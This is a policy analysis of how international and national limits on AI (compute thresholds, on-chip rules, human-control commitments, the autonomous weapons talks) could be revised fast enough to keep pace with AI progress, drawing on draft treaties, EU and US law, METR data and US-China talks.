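*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of an existing system above 10^23. Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each run in writing. Many current systems would exceed the limit, including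 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They would have preferred to limit abilities, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, takes its decisions by consensus. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body with its own Director-General would track chips, review training runs and keep the technical definitions up to date. The draft has three routes to revision:

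- The technical body can change the thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters and other technical rules, subject to a veto by either Council member.
- If inaction would endanger security, the Director-General can change them immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.
- The Council can amend the articles themselves. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council members agree.

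The procedure for ordinary changes is not entirely clear. Article III lets the technical body "propose" changes, while Article IV lets it "modify" the thresholds. The accompanying notes describe quick decisions that a Council member can then veto, which suggests that an ordinary change stands unless one of the two governments vetoes it. If so, an emergency change would be harder to keep than an ordinary one, because both governments would have to approve it within a month.

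If the technical body lowered the draft's strict threshold, it would also have to shrink the clusters the draft permits. The draft allows clusters equal to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At full speed, such a cluster would need about two years to reach the current threshold of 10^24 FLOP, so the 16-chip limit helps enforce the ban. If the threshold were 10^23, the same cluster could break it in 73 days. Shrinking the permitted clusters would bring many more owners under inspection.

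The consensus rule protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them, as Scher and colleagues say. But a fixed compute threshold becomes looser in effect as training methods improve, so a government that wants more freedom can veto each reduction and wait. The draft's ban on research into better training methods would slow this loosening, and Article XIII lets the technical body test new systems to see whether the thresholds are still low enough. If the tests showed that they were not, either government could still refuse to lower them.

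The other parties would have much less say. They could recommend amendments, which the Council would not have to adopt, and attend a review conference every three years, compared with every five under the NPT. Amendments would bind them without their vote or ratification, so they would have even less control than a state outvoted on an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. Scher and colleagues accept this because fewer governments can revise the text faster. The United States might also have trouble at home, because the Senate would be approving a treaty whose main articles the president's representative could later rewrite with China. That is a much broader power than changing the phase-out date of a listed chemical.

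A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and either give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would remain exposed to sabotage or military strikes if it later tried to build superintelligence. A small state might reasonably hesitate to join on these terms. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join because of American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

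An agreement limiting AI could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's separate procedure for technical changes. That would give the other parties a right to object, but it would slow revisions somewhat.

### Five years to write the exit conditions

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks instead when governments should loosen a limit. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a compute threshold similar to MIRI's, that a few weaker AI powers have not joined, and that no party can switch off another's chips. He found no model for loosening a limit in the treaties he surveyed, which include the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the ozone agreements. They have rules for withdrawal, but none specifies what would count as success and end the treaty.

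Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing the limit by how accurately they track the risk, how easily parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have a precedent. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies that expect the limit to end could use the time to prepare for rapid development afterward. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. Progress in safety research tracks the risk best, but there is no agreement on how much progress is enough.

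He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the limit. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would then have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

The new organisation is modelled on the 1985 ozone convention, which put research before cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke proposes that the restrictions apply from the first day and that only the conditions for lifting them be set later. He leaves the final decision to the parties because some governments will fear AI more than others, and an organisation acting alone could set conditions that were too strict or too lax. If the parties seemed unlikely to agree unanimously,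 a chosen group of them could decide instead.

He allows withdrawal because a country outside the agreement might catch up. In his scenario, an outsider obtains enough chips to train a system at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so he sets the notice period at four months. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. He also considers whether a country could plead changed circumstances in this case if the agreement had no withdrawal clause, though negotiators who had discussed the danger could hardly call it unforeseen.

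Finke's five-year deadline strengthens governments that want the limit to end. In the MIRI draft, a party that refuses every proposal leaves the existing threshold in force. Under Finke's terms, a party that refuses both the new conditions and an extension apparently ends the limit, so it can demand large concessions for its consent. His recommendation also contains no procedure for lowering the threshold before the deadline, although he notes that AI would keep improving while the threshold stayed fixed.

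### Rules that expire inside the chip

Aarne and Petrie describe a technology that could make revision almost immediate. Each AI chip would carry a second, tamper-resistant processor that checks what the chip is doing and can refuse to run forbidden work. The rules would be software, so changing them would mean sending an update.

In the basic version, a few major states would each hold a digital key, and a new set of rules would need signatures from all of them. Each set would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without valid rules would lock itself. A majority of the key holders could extend the current rules, so that one government couldn't shut down everyone's computers by refusing to sign.

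Because the rules expire, a government that blocks every update still needs the others' help to keep the old rules running, so it has more to lose by refusing than it would under an ordinary veto. But the extension also makes cheating possible. Once every key holder had signed a stricter update, a majority could secretly extend the old rules and run some of their own data centres on them. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that report which rules they are running, though a government could claim that some of the chips had been lost in transit.

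States could revise limits on AI by vote. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, a state would have to hold four votes to block it alone, and a major power with fewer could fear that others would write rules against its industry. Major powers would therefore probably insist on a veto. Another option is a ratchet, which would allow rules only to become more permissive. This would reassure chip owners, but governments could not tighten the rules if a new danger appeared.

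Some limits cannot be revised through software. The parties would still have to decide which chips need the extra processor and how large a cluster of older chips anyone may own. A country with its own chip factories could start making chips without the processor. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect governments to renegotiate these thresholds continuously and reach some form of consensus each time.

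| Draft | Who can block a change | What happens if nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States or China | The old threshold stays |
| Finke | Any party, unless they choose a smaller group | The agreement ends after five years |
| Aarne and Petrie, rules on chips | Any key holder | A majority extends the old rules, or the chips lock |

### Thresholds in European and American law

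The European Union already has a revisable compute threshold. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The model remains legal, but its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is a first filter, because the developer can argue that its model's abilities don't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities.

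The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure that legislators have authorised it to adopt without a new law. It must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. If neither objects, the new threshold applies throughout the Union. This resembles tacit acceptance, except that a single government cannot opt out of the change or block it, because the Council needs a qualified majority to object.

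The Commission has no such power over the Act's limit on delegating decisions to AI. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, until at least two people have confirmed it (with some exceptions for police and border authorities). Changing that rule requires new legislation. This division seems sensible, because technical progress makes numerical limits obsolete faster than it changes the reasons for having a person check an identification.

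Scholefield and colleagues point out that two American measures included similar powers for officials. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and let the Secretary of Commerce revise the figure. A Californian bill with the same initial threshold would have let a state agency revise it, but the governor vetoed the bill. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, removing the threshold as quickly as an official could have updated it.

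### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join. The convention sets general duties on matters such as transparency and oversight, and has no compute threshold. Article 16 requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to the party.

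Amending the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence under Article 28 is slow. A party, the conference of the parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers can propose a change. The conference gives an opinion on proposals from the others, and the Committee decides whether to approve the text. The amendment comes into force 30 days after every party has accepted it, so each party has what Bélanger and Morin call a hard veto. A non-European party such as Japan would have no vote in the Committee of Ministers but could still block the amendment by not accepting it.

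A party can leave the treaty with a little over three months' notice. This may do little harm while the duties are general, since governments can adapt vague wording through interpretation. But such a short notice period would make the treaty a poor place for a numerical limit.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest international negotiation over a limit on delegating decisions to AI concerns weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. The treaty has no protocol on autonomous weapons, although the ordinary laws of war apply to them.

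Before the CCW's seventh review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for an instrument but not on whether it should be binding. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked governments to give themselves one year to negotiate a protocol and accused some of them of exploiting the consensus rule to prevent progress. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

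Russia delayed the start of the UN talks on killer robots by objecting to the agenda, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026). The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. On 21 November, the delegates announced a compromise that gave them two years to work on rules that might or might not be binding. The mandate is to "develop" rules because some delegations refused to "negotiate", according to the conference president, Julien Thoni, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international ‘killer robots’ pact*. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the verb as "elaborate", which may be another translation of the same word.

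Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, attributes the weak result to Russia's opposition. Most countries supported binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the agreement a "significant achievement" and urged governments to start work the following Monday.

If the CCW's members agree on a protocol on autonomous weapons, it will bind only the states that accept it, starting six months after the twentieth acceptance. Revising it would probably follow the same path as the CCW's protocol on mines. Governments adopted a stricter version of that protocol in May 1996, and it came into force in December 1998 for the states that had accepted it. By then, governments that thought it too weak had negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside the CCW. They could also negotiate a separate treaty on autonomous weapons, but Russia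 and the United States would probably stay out, as they did from the Ottawa Convention.

Thoni expects the talks to sort weapons into those that international law can prohibit and those it can only regulate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. With two such lists, a revision could move a type of weapon from one to the other. Negotiators could put the lists in an annex that can be amended by tacit acceptance. Governments that would not accept the word "negotiate" are unlikely to agree to this procedure soon.

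### Nuclear launches and dismissals

The other two delegation limits are simpler to change, for opposite reasons. In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account of the meeting, but they signed no treaty, so changing the commitment requires no ratification or notice period. The two governments could extend the principle to early warning systems, which it does not expressly cover, by adding a sentence to their accounts of another summit. Either could also abandon it secretly, and the other would have great difficulty finding out, because neither lets foreigners inspect its nuclear command system.

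California's 2026 law bans firing workers by a decision of AI alone. The legislature can tighten, loosen or repeal it with a majority in both houses and the governor's signature. The hard part of any revision would be defining how much a manager must do before the decision counts as human, a problem the weapons negotiators also face. Employers cannot give notice and withdraw from a state law, but they can lobby for an exception or move the jobs to another state.

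## Whether revision could keep pace with AI

Rules on AI are too new to show how well their revision procedures work, but the pace of AI progress can be compared with the pace of treaty revision. The usual measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the results to estimate each AI system's time horizon. A system with a time horizon of one hour completes about half the tasks that take a person an hour.

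METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the task length at which systems succeed 80 percent of the time. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, put the doubling time at roughly four months.

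| Time a revision takes | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (emergency change in the MIRI draft) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months (objection period for the EU threshold) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 14 months (Montreal Protocol adjustment) | 4 times | 11 times | 28 times |
| 26 months (the same, after missing one annual deadline) | 13 times | 91 times | 475 times |

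METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was only a lower bound of 16 hours. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which cut the values for recent systems by up to 20 percent, so the doubling time since 2024 is probably slightly longer than 89 days. It also described its June figures as not robust. The fastest rate is therefore the least certain, and METR's data are not yet enough to tell whether it has continued.

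If the value of leaving grows as quickly as task length, and each revision can at most double the value of staying, the formula for revision speed requires a new revision every seven months even at the slowest rate. A 14-month procedure is too slow to meet that requirement.

### Task length and the value of leaving

The length of the tasks an AI system can complete is a poor guide to what a state would gain by leaving a treaty. METR's tasks are mainly programming jobs, and a system that can handle a four-hour job instead of a two-hour one is not necessarily twice as valuable to an army or an economy. Value can also rise suddenly, because a system that can almost break into a well-defended network is of little use to an attacker, but a slightly better one may be very valuable.

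How AI progress affects a treaty limit also depends on the type of limit. A rule that an officer must approve each strike delays each strike by seconds or minutes. The delay matters more if an enemy's weapons react faster, but how much it matters has little to do with whether an AI system can finish a week's programming.

A treaty would also change the trend, which METR measured while companies were free to train ever larger systems. Finke expects some progress to continue under a cap on training computation, because data and methods would keep improving, but the rate would presumably be lower. If one state leaves, others may soon follow. If the United States and China both left in the same month, each would gain less than it had expected to gain as the only one to leave.

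The figures of 4, 11 and 28 are therefore best read as a rough measure of how outdated a limit's assumptions could be by the time a revision takes effect. The gain from leaving the treaty could have grown by much less, or by more.

### Limits that move by formula

Governments can agree in advance on how a limit will change. The London schedule for CFCs was a simple version, since one decision fixed the cuts for 1995, 1997 and 2000. A compute threshold could follow improvements in training methods. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every H months, the threshold L after t months should be

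L(t) = L(0) × 2^(−t/H).

With a halving time (H) of 12 months, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 5 × 10^23 after one year and 2.5 × 10^23 after two, without a vote.

The main objection is that the parties have to guess the halving time H, and any error compounds. If the computation actually halves every six months, the threshold after two years should be 6.25 × 10^22, a quarter of what the formula gives. Regular measurements could replace the guess, but developers keep their best training methods secret, so the measured rate of decline could be too low.

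But a formula only has to do better than a fixed number. In the same example, a threshold that stayed at 10^24 would be 16 times too high after two years, compared with four times under the formula. The formula also changes who benefits from deadlock, because the limit keeps falling until the parties agree to stop it. A government that wants looser limits therefore gains nothing by blocking every decision.

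Limits on the rate of progress would need updating less often, because better AI would not weaken them. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. But to enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to measure how quickly a company's systems were improving, which is much harder than counting chips.

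### A standing council

Delegating revision to a small body saves time, and the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose is meant to do this. Finke considers letting a council of AI safety experts decide when to loosen a limit. The council could compare the probability of human extinction over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement.

He objects that governments would not accept the answer. One might worry most about unemployment and another about AI systems that escape human control, and they might be more or less cautious than the experts. They would see the council as a loss of sovereignty and be less willing to join.

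One reply is to ask the experts narrower questions. Finke suggests a list of technical problems, like the prize problems in mathematics, that researchers would have to solve before development could continue. One might be to prove that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs. The Montreal Protocol's panels have a similarly limited role, since they supply assessments and governments make the decisions. But answering a narrow question resolves fewer concerns. For example, a proof about harmful outputs would not reassure a government that fears mass unemployment.

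The parties could also limit how much the council can change a threshold, for example to a factor of three in any year, and keep larger changes for themselves. A legislature would then know roughly what it was ratifying, which it would not under the MIRI draft's open-ended amendment power.

### Emergency changes confirmed later

The MIRI draft allows its Director-General to make emergency changes. These are fast enough at any of the measured rates, but they would last beyond 30 days only if both the United States and China recognised the emergency.

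A temporary loosening would be a worse problem, because its effects could be permanent. If an emergency change raised the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP for a month, 10,000 H100 chips running at their rated speed could complete a run at the new limit in about 12 days. The developer would still have the system after the limit returned to 10^24.

The parties could allow emergency changes only to tighten the rules, so that a mistake would delay developers by a month. They could also let a change stand for 90 days unless both governments rejected it. That would make the power more useful but also more frightening, since a government might suspect its rival of persuading the Director-General to halt a promising training run. Applying every emergency limit to both countries equally would reduce the suspicion, unless only one of them had a run under way.

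Emergency changes also depend on someone noticing the emergency. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, warned that the companies building leading models may not know in advance when one will cross a limit. Some emergency changes would therefore come too late to prevent the event that prompted them.

### Limits that expire unless renewed

An expiry date forces governments to reconsider a limit, and Finke thinks it could serve as a stopgap while the parties work out better conditions. But companies and other interested groups also know from the date when to press for the limit to end. The parties might have to add rules against preparing for the expiry, and these rules would be hard to enforce.

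Governments could let a majority renew the limit, as the parties to the NPT could in 1995. A single country could not then end the limit by refusing to vote for renewal, although it could still withdraw. Governments could also renew the limit well before it expires, as Harstad recommends for climate agreements. More frequent renewals would keep the terms more current, but they would discourage spending on inspections and monitored chips that might have no use a year later.

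### Limits on kinds of decision

A rule that reserves a kind of decision for people might not need updating. The most recent example is from 19 November 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The understanding does not refer to any particular system, ability or amount of computation, so progress in AI does not make it obsolete.

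The US-China agreement also has no published text, and neither government included it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. Bessent also said that AI should not authorise major military operations on its own, which is narrower than "any military decisions". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major, and that neither has explained how it would monitor compliance.

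Volný asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every attack. In an operation with 500 drone strikes, the first reading requires one human decision and the second requires 500. The strongest objection to this kind of limit is that practice can change completely while the wording stays the same. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

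Revision could more easily keep pace with AI if a treaty covered decisions that are rare and leave a person time to think. The clearest case is the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which Biden and Xi reserved for people in 2024. The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions, and many of them take seconds, so the parties would have to keep revising what counts as human involvement. Revising that definition would probably take longer than changing a numerical limit, because it affects how armies train and fight.

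### Loosening and tightening

Loosening a limit on AI mostly benefits the states with the most chips and the best engineers, because they can use the higher limit first. Finke assumes the United States is about seven months ahead of China, so American companies would probably gain most from a higher compute threshold. Tightening a limit mostly benefits states that fear the technology and those that are behind and want the leader to stop. It hurts the leader most, but it also hurts owners of small clusters if the new threshold subjects them to inspection for the first time.

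A government that tightens a limit unnecessarily loses time and income but can reverse the decision. Loosening a limit too early, however, may allow a dangerous system, and tightening the limit again does not erase that system or its copies. If wrongly loosening would do nine times as much harm as wrongly keeping a limit, loosening is worthwhile only if the probability p that it is safe satisfies 9(1 − p) < p, which means p must be above 90 percent.

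This favours requiring a higher majority to loosen a limit than to tighten it. Of ten parties, six might be enough to tighten and eight to loosen, so that five states could block tightening and three could block loosening. But a state might refuse to join a treaty that is easier to tighten than to relax. If it joined and later needed relief, it might find leaving easier than winning eight votes. The ratchet for AI chips that Aarne and Petrie discuss has the opposite bias, towards loosening.

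As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models, so a rule that makes tightening difficult lets the limit loosen by default. The parties could avoid this by lowering the threshold according to a formula that keeps roughly the same abilities out of reach, and applying the two majorities to departures from the formula. They would still argue about whether the formula was accurate.

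### What would still slow revision

All these designs need the consent of the strongest states, which tend to prefer vetoes. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reports. His government also tried to remove tacit acceptance from the shipping talks when it expected to lose. The United States would probably accept a fast procedure only if it could veto any change, and China would then want the same right. A two-member council with vetoes can be very fast when both governments agree, but it doesn't help when they disagree.

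Delegating decisions to experts also gives companies a reason to influence the experts. Finke expects developers to work hard to satisfy any condition for loosening a limit, whatever its purpose, and other groups to work to keep the limit even after development becomes safe. The companies also hold much of the relevant knowledge. Free Press Journal reports that Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. He was answering calls by American executives to slow down, so people already suspect vested interests behind calls for limits as well as behind calls to loosen them. Choosing experts from several countries and publishing their methods would help, as long as publication did not reveal important secrets.

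Inspections can lag behind a new limit even when the parties change the limit overnight. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of about one in 1,000 new chips in detail. If a government had tampered with 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the parties then cut a compute threshold to a tenth of its previous level, 100 tampered chips could break the limit as quickly as 1,000 could before, and the chance of catching one would fall to about 10 percent. To keep the original chance, inspectors would have to sample ten times as many chips. They would need more laboratories and staff, which would take time to add.

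A revision would also have to come before rivals outside the agreement caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next country did. On the second estimate, there would be time for one 14-month revision. These estimates are rough, and Finke's figure of four months to build a data centre suggests that rivals could catch up sooner.

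An outsider may not have to build anything if it can rent chips abroad. Chinese organisations have rented computing capacity in overseas data centres without buying restricted hardware, according to TechRadar, and the United States issued new rules against this in November 2026. A treaty on AI would need similar rules in every country that hosts large data centres. Without them, the outsider's delay could shrink to the time it takes to sign a contract and train a system.

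### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would have to run any of these procedures, and so far they have mostly agreed to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first session in September, four months later, which is about one doubling at the rate Anthropic reports. They discussed a hotline for AI incidents, and Bessent said he wanted protocols for risks such as out-of-control AI agents (Now Finance, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

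Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails before the Washington summit (Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis*), but the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The next round of the dialogue was scheduled for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

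The second round was supposed to go further. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent listed its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the incident channel. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date as 27 November and said officials were preparing the round within the two countries' trade consultations. This link to trade ties the dialogue to a difficult relationship. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

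In December the Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Shenzhen summit. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

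Senior Chinese advisers were meanwhile rejecting a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that any restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such restrictions would be based on capability, whereas the American drafts rely mainly on computation. Still, Gao and the other speakers saw room for cooperation on safety. Gong urged the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

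In seven months, the two governments have produced one confirmed round of talks, an incident channel without agreed definitions and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. They have no numerical limit to revise. The incident channel may be the most useful for later revision, because an emergency procedure depends on prompt reports and the channel could start working before any treaty exists.

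### Gradual erosion and sudden abandonment

Faster revision may also be the wrong aim. When revision is easy, a government that wants a looser limit can ask for a small increase, and the others will usually agree rather than risk losing a member. The next request starts from the new limit. If a limit rises by 10 percent at each of four meetings a year, it more than triples in three years, even though the parties never voted on an increase that large. Russia first asked for higher flank limits under the CFE Treaty and later asked for them to be removed, which gives this argument some support.

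The opposite danger is that a government that cannot change a limit will abandon it entirely. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty after Russia refused to allow a missile defense site in Alaska, although an early concession might only have delayed the withdrawal. The NPT is a counterexample, since its parties have never amended it and only one state has announced its withdrawal.

Whether easy revision or a rigid rule limits an activity better depends on how likely the treaty is to collapse and how much the activity would then increase. Suppose a treaty limits some activity to 100 units a year. With easy revision, the limit rises by 10 percent a year, to 161 after five years, and nobody leaves. With a rigid rule, it stays at 100 until a major party withdraws, after which the activity jumps to 1,000. The rigid rule gives a lower expected level in the fifth year only if the chance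 of collapse is below about 1.4 percent a year. If a collapse would raise the activity only to 200, that threshold rises to about 17 percent.

The case for flexibility is therefore strongest when having no treaty would be much worse than having a weakened one. But the calculation assumes that each extra unit does the same harm. If the danger begins at, say, 150 units, a limit that has gradually risen to 161 may be nearly as bad as no limit. People who fear that AI beyond a certain ability could escape human control have this kind of danger in mind, so they see a series of small concessions as a slower way of ending up with no limit.

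Governments could combine the two approaches by setting a working limit that they can change quickly, below an outer limit that they can change only with everyone's consent. The herring states could adjust quotas every year but never let the total catch exceed what scientists consider the point of collapse. For AI, the working limit could be a compute threshold, but the outer limit could not, because the same number of operations produces more capable systems every year. The outer limit would have to forbid an ability or reserve a kind of decision for people, and the parties would have to define it precisely enough for inspectors to recognise a violation.
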